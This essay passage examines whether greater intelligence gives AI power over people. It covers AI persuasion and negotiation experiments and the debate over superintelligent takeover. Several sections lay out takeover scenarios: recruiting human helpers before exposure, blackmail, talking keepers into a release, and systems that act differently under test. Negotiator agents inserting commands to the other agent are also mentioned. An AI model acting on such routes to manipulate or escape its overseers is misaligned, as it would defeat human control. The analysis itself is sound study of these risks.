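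Trainees who scored higher on tests of reasoning predicted more accurately what the others would do. When they moved second, they also distinguished more sharply between partners who had sent money and those who had kept it. They were more willing to wait for a larger payment, and they stayed longer in a job where leaving early carried a large financial penalty.

More able drivers tended to be better at prediction, more patient and more selective in cooperating. It is less clear how much they gained from other people as a result. In a game played once, a driver who sends money back ends up with less than one who keeps it, though the same habit could win him loyal partners over the years. Staying in the job is mostly evidence that a driver could plan his own life. The findings are also only correlations, so schooling or family background may explain some of them.

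A manager's job depends more directly on other people. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared the IQ scores of 379 middle managers in seven multinational companies with how others rated their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. According to *The Psychologist*, the decline was statistically clear above 128.

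Dean Simonton, one of the three, had earlier predicted such a peak at about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the group being led. On the usual IQ scale, that means an IQ of 118 for the leader of a group that averages 100. He reasoned that followers benefit from a leader who can solve problems they can't, but only if they can understand the solution. The results fit one part of this explanation well. Very clever managers made less use of methods that work, such as inspiring people and helping them reach their goals, though they didn't bully or neglect their staff more than others did.

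The ratings show how leaders seemed to the people around them, and a manager can seem remote and still get good results. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in a strategic role, where others judge a leader mainly on whether targets are met. The sample could also explain some of the decline. Brilliant people who lead well may have risen above middle management, leaving those who lead badly. Managers with a modest IQ probably got the job because of other strengths. Only about 3% of the general population scores above 128, so the evidence about the highest scores probably comes from few managers.

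### How little campaigns change votes

AI systems vary far more in ability than managers do, and researchers can test thousands of conversations with each. Most of this research concerns political persuasion, where human professionals have a poor record. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. The average effect was zero, both in those experiments and in nine new ones they ran, which added substantial evidence on personal contact such as canvassing.

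Campaigns did change some minds when they reached people long before the election, but the effect faded before anybody voted. Campaigns could also do better by finding out who was open to persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe in a brief for campaigners how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to identify such voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls, experience and intuition. The improvement came from better information about whom to talk to, rather than from canvassers becoming more persuasive.

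These figures are a harsh standard for AI, since most Americans in a general election already have a party. Experiments with chatbots usually ask about a single policy a few minutes after the conversation, and people's answers to such questions are easier to change. The effect was smaller when a chatbot argued about the candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

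The fairest comparison gives AI and human persuaders the same task in one experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as videos made by people. On immigration, a little over half of each effect remained after five weeks. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or claimed to be human. The researchers estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 using ordinary methods, but that it would be much harder to reach large numbers of voters because they have to be willing to talk to the chatbot.

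*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four newer models, from 2025, raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. The advertisement lasted at most a minute, but the chatbots wrote about 600 words each and answered objections, so some of the gap may come from spending longer with the voter.

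### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what drives such gains in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models of very different sizes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers measured persuasion by how much further those ratings moved than the ratings of people who had no persuasive conversation.

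Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but refined differently, were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

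Training aimed at persuasion could make up for a model's small size. The researchers trained a second program on past conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one of the GPT-4o versions achieved. The model improved through feedback from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, which no human persuader could collect alone, while its general ability stayed the same.

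Information about the listener helped the models surprisingly little. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party, but none of these methods added more than a point. Techniques that psychologists recommend didn't help either. Appealing to the listener's moral values, for example, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction was to give facts and evidence, which made the models 27% more persuasive than the bare instruction did.

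The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, with each additional claim associated with an average of 0.3 more points of persuasion. But models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

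The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, that instruction made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

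### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

A machine that can produce facts without pause might beat even the best human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in typed conversations about ten British policies. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the human persuaders moved opinion by the following amounts:

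| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by about four points. No single person did better than the AI once luck was taken into account.

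The AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and pace. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The slower AI's listeners also felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. Their ratings of learning and argument quality fell about twice as far as their ratings of how well the AI had understood them.

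This suggests that the AI beat the debaters through speed and a vast store of information. If it had understood its listeners much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead at the slower pace. Still, matching coached debating champions at their own speed takes ability, and the AI did it without days of preparation.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of claims it made, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation when they slowed it down. The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results, though. After coaching, the debaters made only about four or five claims per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12, so each claim, or something else they said, must have been more persuasive. The test conditions also favored the AI, because the canvassers usually work face to face and nobody could paste in prepared text or type while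 waiting for an answer.

Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. An AI with a bad case might therefore persuade people nearly as well in such a conversation as one with a good case, as long as nobody checks its claims.

### Bargaining with programs

A negotiator has to give something up, and the other side can walk away. Experiments with people suggest that intelligence helps negotiators find a good deal more than it helps them take a larger share of it. In a 1998 study of business students, Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman found that cognitive ability made no difference in haggling over a single price. When pairs could trade several issues against one another, those with higher cognitive ability reached agreements that were better for both sides. An intelligent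 buyer can't see the lowest price the seller would accept, but she may notice that he cares more about the delivery date than she does.

Most recent experiments with language models set one model against another. In a 2025 paper, Michelle Vaccaro, Sinan Aral and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure. Agents that were friendly, expressed gratitude or asked questions were more likely to reach a deal, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some entrants also had their agents put commands in messages, hoping the other agent would obey them, a trick that works only on software.

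Also in 2025, Shenzhe Zhu, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues had models haggle over consumer goods on behalf of buyers and sellers. The deals varied greatly between models, and more capable models generally got better ones. Some models overspent or agreed to unreasonable prices. A better model can avoid these mistakes, so part of the stronger models' advantage comes from their opponents' weakness and should shrink when both sides use good models. Neither study shows how much a capable AI could gain against an experienced human negotiator who is free to end the conversation and ask for advice.

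### From changed opinions to small acts

People can agree with a policy without acting on it. To test whether AI could also get people to act, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI averaging about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

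The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the methods. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and method, so there could still be a moderate link between the two effects. But opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the AI got the extra signatures mostly from people who already supported it but hadn't got round to signing.

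In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, either an AI or a canvasser from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had spent seven years raising money for. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective. The money was real, but the most anyone could lose was the pound they had just been given.

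### What a plan would need from people

A plan that depends on other people usually needs them to keep giving up time, money or safety. The persuasive effects measured so far don't last well enough for that. In September 2026, the researchers again asked people about the policies they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others.

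An AI could keep talking to the same people, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, strengthen it or annoy people. The participants were also paid volunteers, and no one in the conversation argued for the other side. Someone deciding whether to hand over a password or risk her job can take time to think, ask a colleague and hear from people who want her to refuse.

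How useful persuasion is also depends on how many people have to agree. Among participants who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Suppose, very generously, that an AI could win a burdensome favour from an opponent just as often, and that people decide independently. A plan that needs all of five particular opponents would then succeed about 2.5% of the time, while one that needs any one of the five would succeed about 96% of the time. Such persuasive skill would be of little use for steering a whole committee, but could be enough to find one employee who will open a door.

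When people obey at a cost to themselves or others, argument may have little to do with it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. In one early version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When the instructions came from someone who appeared to be another volunteer, only 4 of 20 did. The two versions differed mainly in the authority of the person giving the instructions, though historians and psychologists still argue about how many of the volunteers believed the shocks were real.

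An AI usually has no such authority unless a person or institution gives it some, and even then people can refuse. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a software maintainer had refused what an AI agent pressed him to accept.

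## The dispute over whether a superintelligence would meet friction

Adam Elkus thinks most stories about an AI taking over the world leave out refusals like this one. His essay in The New Atlantis retells a story by the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which an AI with no body persuades, bribes and blackmails people in positions of trust. By the time governments notice, rogue officers are ready to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. In another story, from the forum LessWrong, a language model built to make profits escapes from its company, wins the help of China and Iran, and wrecks American society within weeks. The AI in both stories carries out its plans without having to struggle and improvise as the people do.

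Elkus's argument against these stories has four steps:

1. Other people's minds will always be partly unpredictable, unknowable and uncontrollable, and their interests often differ from the planner's.
2. A machine without a body depends on people to carry out its plans.
3. Intelligence is itself subject to friction. People can't fully control even the mindless machines they design, which is why researchers find it so hard to make AI systems do what their makers intend.
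4. A machine that tried to take over would therefore meet resistance too, so stories in which only humans meet it are bad fiction.

Besides Putin's invasion of Ukraine, Elkus cites masking during the Covid-19 pandemic. He thinks American health agencies, universities and charities were together comparable to a superintelligence because they could process a vast amount of information. Yet they failed to get the public to wear masks, a far easier task than conquering humanity. He admits that they weren't a single mind, but says the same of an AI that has to act through many separate systems. Blaming the public's irrationality doesn't help the planner, because a good policy has to allow for how people will really respond.

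He exaggerates the failure. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who said they regularly wore a mask in shops rose from 65% in June 2020 to 85% in August. Officials had also told people early on not to buy masks, a mistake that a cleverer planner might have avoided. Mask-wearing also needed hundreds of millions of people to cooperate for months, whereas a conspirator may need only a few people for a short time.

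Elkus concedes that none of his objections decisively refutes the takeover stories. He complains that in these stories, human selfishness and unreasonableness always help the machine and never hinder it. He would prefer a black comedy in which the machine first simulates its takeover. Swindlers cheat it, much of its data turns out to be fakes from other AI systems, and elderly homeowners block its attempts to acquire property. It decides that people aren't worth ruling and tries to moderate a social media site instead, which also goes badly.

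The best-known takeover scenario, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), allows for some resistance. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, summarises it. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it becomes far more capable. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, which it would have no reason to do if it expected no resistance, and acts openly only when it is ready.

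### A few helpers among many people

A plan that needs only a few helpers can succeed even if many people refuse to help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They expect an AI to get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

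Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software has already led crowds to act without anyone intending it to. A language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, so many of them protested that the company's researchers were surprised, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. But the people who came for the parade gave up only an evening, and the protesters only the time to write a complaint. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

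Approaching many people also increases the risk that one of them will expose the plan. Suppose each person agrees to help with probability *p*, exposes the plan with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores the request. If the AI asks them one at a time and never runs out of people to ask, it finds a helper before anyone exposes it with probability *p*/(*p* + *r*). If one person in a thousand would help and one in a thousand would expose it, its chance of finding one helper before being exposed is 50%, and its chance of finding five is about 3%. If nine people would help for each one who would expose it, these chances are 90% and 59%. Intelligence can improve this ratio, because a good judge of character would approach people who are short of money or already sympathetic, and would ask for favours that look harmless.

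If the AI asks everyone at once, the outcome depends on speed. With the first set of odds, 10,000 requests would produce about ten helpers and ten people willing to expose the AI. Helpers who only have to type in a password may finish before anyone acts on the reports, but helpers who need a month in a laboratory probably won't. The authorities also have to see that the reports matter, and ordinary scammers survive constant complaints because most complaints lead to no action.

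The AI's helpers would also have their own goals, and it couldn't easily watch them. A man it paid to build something could take the money and disappear. The AI could pay him in stages and ask for photographs, but it couldn't take him to court. A crime boss in prison handles this problem through lieutenants who carry out his threats, whom he usually recruited before his arrest.

An AI with money could avoid much of this by hiring people for ordinary work. In Hayek's example, users of tin respond to a mine closure they have never heard of. Similarly, a machine shop will make a part without asking what it is for, as long as it believes the customer will pay. This works best for common goods and services, since suppliers of dangerous ones may check who their customers are.

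### Doing without people

An AI without a body needs people only for tasks that other machines can't do. With internet access, it can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems without a human accomplice.

Robots could take over some of the physical work. Yudkowsky and Soares think software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a very capable AI could get more out of the same machines if it took control of them by hacking them or tricking their owners. Companies might also choose to put an AI in charge of a fleet of robots. The longer it takes to build a superintelligence, the more robots there will be for it to use.

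Replacing a few accomplices is much easier than replacing the workforce that keeps an AI running. Its chips need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do most of the mining, building and repair work needed to supply them. An AI that killed everybody before it had enough robots to do this work would soon stop running.

The AI needs these workers only to keep doing their jobs, not to support its plan. They could stop, but first they would have to know that something was wrong and accept the harm of shutting down computers that hospitals and banks also depend on. Elkus is right that a machine would depend on people for a long time, but that dependence protects people only if they are able and willing to stop helping it.

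### Winning despite friction

A side can win despite friction if its opponent suffers more from it. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait had trouble with cloud cover, bombs and its own generals, and still won within weeks. An AI whose plans often went wrong could likewise win if it noticed and corrected its mistakes faster than its opponents corrected theirs.

*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival it in numbers and resources. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That estimate depends on how much computing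 power each copy needs, which was a guess when he wrote.

Copies might also work together better than people do. An army may run away because each soldier wants to save his own life, but copies that care only about a shared goal would not have that reason to desert. They would still have to tell one another what each had seen, and physical obstacles such as mud could still delay them. Copies with different instructions or experiences might also come to want different things, which would bring back the problems of hidden interests.

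Bostrom lists six abilities, which he calls superpowers, that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to win supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it and influence governments. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, hacking, inventing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to acquire the rest. For example, an AI good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked.

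Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. By definition, an AI with the superpower of social manipulation would overcome most human resistance. The definition leaves open whether any machine could reach that level, the point Elkus disputes. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, also says that the AI would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring people and resources under its control. The physical means are a separate assumption, because greater intelligence doesn't automatically provide them.

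### Defenders with AI of their own

Elkus adds that the machine would face people who have powerful machines too. They could use AI to find weaknesses in software before an attacker does, or to notice that a hundred small companies are all buying parts for the same device. Bostrom's definition covers this, since the rest of civilisation includes other AI systems. The larger the gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest, the less these other systems would help.

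*Resources for Chapter 6*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". One difficulty is that defenders must be able to trust their own AI. A copy of the system they are guarding against may share its aims, while an older and simpler system may miss what the newer one is doing.

Defenders can also change the rules. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried that a trading program could gather trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets for good, or make everyone buy shares in person and on paper, than let one trader dominate them. The program's skill would then be of very little use. It could try to escape notice by spreading its holdings over thousands of companies, so the defence works only if someone notices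 in time.

The number of attempts also matters. If 50 AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 39%. But the attempts would probably not be independent. People might respond to an early failure by shutting down similar systems, which would lower the chance of a later takeover, but later systems might also be more capable and learn from the failure.

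### Whether intelligence brings power

Part of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Many AI researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in many areas. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) points out that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin was capable, but he got his way largely because a party, a police force and an army obeyed him. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals makes it true by definition that a more intelligent machine achieves more of its goals. The claim that intelligence leads to power needs evidence if intelligence instead means understanding a situation and choosing well.

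The usual evidence that greater intelligence brings power is that humans dominate chimpanzees, although human brains are only moderately larger and more complex. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without bringing such power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be cleverer than us without ruling us, as an elephant is cleverer than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

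Chapman writes in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He thinks they gained power in the last few thousand years by accumulating culture, while their inborn intelligence stayed much the same. He may be underrating early humans. A member of the reading group noted that they spread all over the planet when chimpanzees did not.

Even if Chapman is right about culture, this doesn't make AI less powerful. Children need years to learn what their parents know, but a company can copy a skill from one AI system to a million others in the time it takes to transfer a file. If humans became powerful by passing on what they learned, machines that share skills much faster could become powerful without being much cleverer than people.

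The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better machines would gain power so easily. In a 2025 guide to their work, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design. They give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay does obvious harm, because the institution is hard to reform.

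The words "should be" make this partly a recommendation. People can refuse to give an AI access to bank accounts and weapons, but competing companies may grant it to save time. A more persuasive AI may also find it easier to get people to lift a limit. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, one of the two said that their framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity".

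Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They also expect that it will not be meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think forecasting differs from chess, where very fast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

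Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect that evolution made humans as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes mostly from tools and training rather than biology, so better AI would also improve human forecasters. This makes their prediction harder to test, because people using AI could match an AI working alone while contributing very little themselves.

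AI systems have come close to the best individual forecasters in tournaments, which counts somewhat against the first prediction. The second is still largely untested. In experiments, AI has changed people's opinions and persuaded them to give signatures and small gifts, but no one knowingly gave up anything that mattered much to them.

### How far ahead a better mind could see

A machine that could foresee how everybody would react would meet little friction, but the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that no machine could. He reasoned that errors in a forecast build up as it extends further ahead, and that reducing them takes exponentially more computation, so beyond some point extra intelligence is of little use.

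In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to think humans are close to them. His main evidence was the superforecasters, who had an average Brier score of 0.125 in the first year of their tournament, compared with 0.185 for the other participants (lower is better). They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably did this without considering vastly more factors than everyone else.

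Sotala thinks an AI could predict better than people by keeping more in mind. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually manage about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict the results of Poland's change from socialism to a market economy, and he got much of it right. Less expert people named only two of these factors and mostly followed their political opinions. An AI might follow thousands of causes at once and pursue many lines of inquiry in parallel.

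A larger model could still make the kind of mistake the professor made. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had said it would. Sotala notes that the professor could add the government's caution to his next model. But he learned of that caution only by waiting to see what the government did, and a government that knew somebody was using such a model might have reason to hide its intentions.

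Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters become real experts, while intelligence analysts and parole officers tend not to. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. Without repetition and feedback, even a very intelligent analyst would have trouble becoming an expert.

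Sotala replies that an AI could learn about people from the enormous record of their online conversations, much as a chess player studies old games and tries to guess the next move. Simple statistical methods can already judge someone's personality from Facebook "likes" slightly better than the person's friends can. Learning from this record should work well for behaviour that appears in it often. But it contains far fewer examples of people deciding whether to help an AI seize power, and the AI could collect more only by asking people, which might expose it.

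Sotala expects an AI to win, if it does, the way a strong player wins most games, by responding better than its opponent as the situation changes, rather than by planning for every contingency in advance. This answers Lawrence well, since a planner that can keep correcting its course doesn't need long-range forecasts. It answers Elkus less well, because each correction depends on reports from the world, which people can falsify. Sotala concludes that a takeover within days or weeks remains plausible, meaning only that he found no practical limit that rules it out. He also leaves open how far defenders could use specialised AI to detect a more general one.

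### What slows down a country of geniuses

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI could do. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asked how much such a country would gain from its intelligence, and named five things that would hold it back:

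- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take time to divide, and an experiment on animals can't run faster than the animals live.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but need results from larger accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
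- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and fears slow down useful technologies, and AI can't do many things without breaking the law or harming somebody.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Amodei expected his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the usual speed, far less than the number of AI copies and their speed of thought would suggest. He was less confident about economic growth in poor countries, which depends more on people and institutions, and he doubted that an AI could solve the problem of planning a socialist economy.

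He also thought that several of these limits would weaken with time. An AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on animals, or help make clinical trials less bureaucratic. Greater intelligence can therefore achieve more in ten years than in one, even when it can't speed up any particular experiment.

Amodei's constraint from people works differently for an AI that wants to seize power. An AI that respects the law will wait for a regulator to approve a drug, but one that ignores the law is held back only if people can stop it. Amodei mentioned this exception in 2024 but set it aside because his essay was about AI that shares human aims.

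In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He noted that it could control existing robots and could manipulate or pay people. In September 2026 he called for AI companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of development. His views are consistent, because friction that delays a cure for cancer by years may do little to delay a cyberattack.

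### Predicting and directing the machine

People who want to direct a superintelligence would meet friction as well. Elkus argues that intelligence is subject to friction because people can't fully control the machines they build. If so, people may have as much trouble directing a machine as it has directing them. Even Jack Clark, who builds AI systems as one of Anthropic's founders, describes AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*).

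In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can predict everything a more intelligent agent will do, for the same reason that a weaker chess player can't predict a stronger one's moves. But a predictor doesn't always have to reason as well as the agent. A developer can copy an AI system, put the copy in a test situation and watch what it does, which nobody can do with a general or a prime minister. Testing the copy gives the developer information that partly makes up for the difference in intelligence.

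Tests are less likely to reveal rare behaviour. If a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 tests have a 74% chance of missing it, but at ten million uses a day it will happen about a thousand times. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. A clever enough system that was hiding something could pass every test its developers had thought of.

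Outcomes may be easier to predict than actions, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues from the example of the chess engine Stockfish. But a chess player can predict that Stockfish will win only because she knows it is trying to win. Developers shape an AI's aims through training but can't yet reliably tell what aims it ended up with. If they are wrong about a superintelligence's aims, they can't predict the outcome just from knowing that it will succeed.

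People could ask a superintelligence for advice, as a minister asks an engineer about floods, but without knowing its biases as the minister knows the engineer's. They could also reward it for good results, but if they judge its work by how good it looks to them, they may train it to produce work that only looks good. The difference is harder to see when the system understands the work better than the person checking it.

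An obedient superintelligence would remove the conflict of interest, but it might still be hard to direct. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give such a system sensible instructions. An ant that could give orders to humans might ask for more sugar, but it could say nothing useful about medicine or trade. If people understood a superintelligence's options as poorly, they could ask for results they already know they want, but would have to leave most of the important choices to the system.

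The alternative is to limit what the system can do, as the father did when he shut the garden gate. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI this way without first giving it the right aims, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard. Their view is more convincing for a system that people can watch and switch off than for one that already runs a company's computers. A toddler can't open the gate, but a superintelligence might find a way out that its keepers hadn't thought of, or persuade one of them to let it out.
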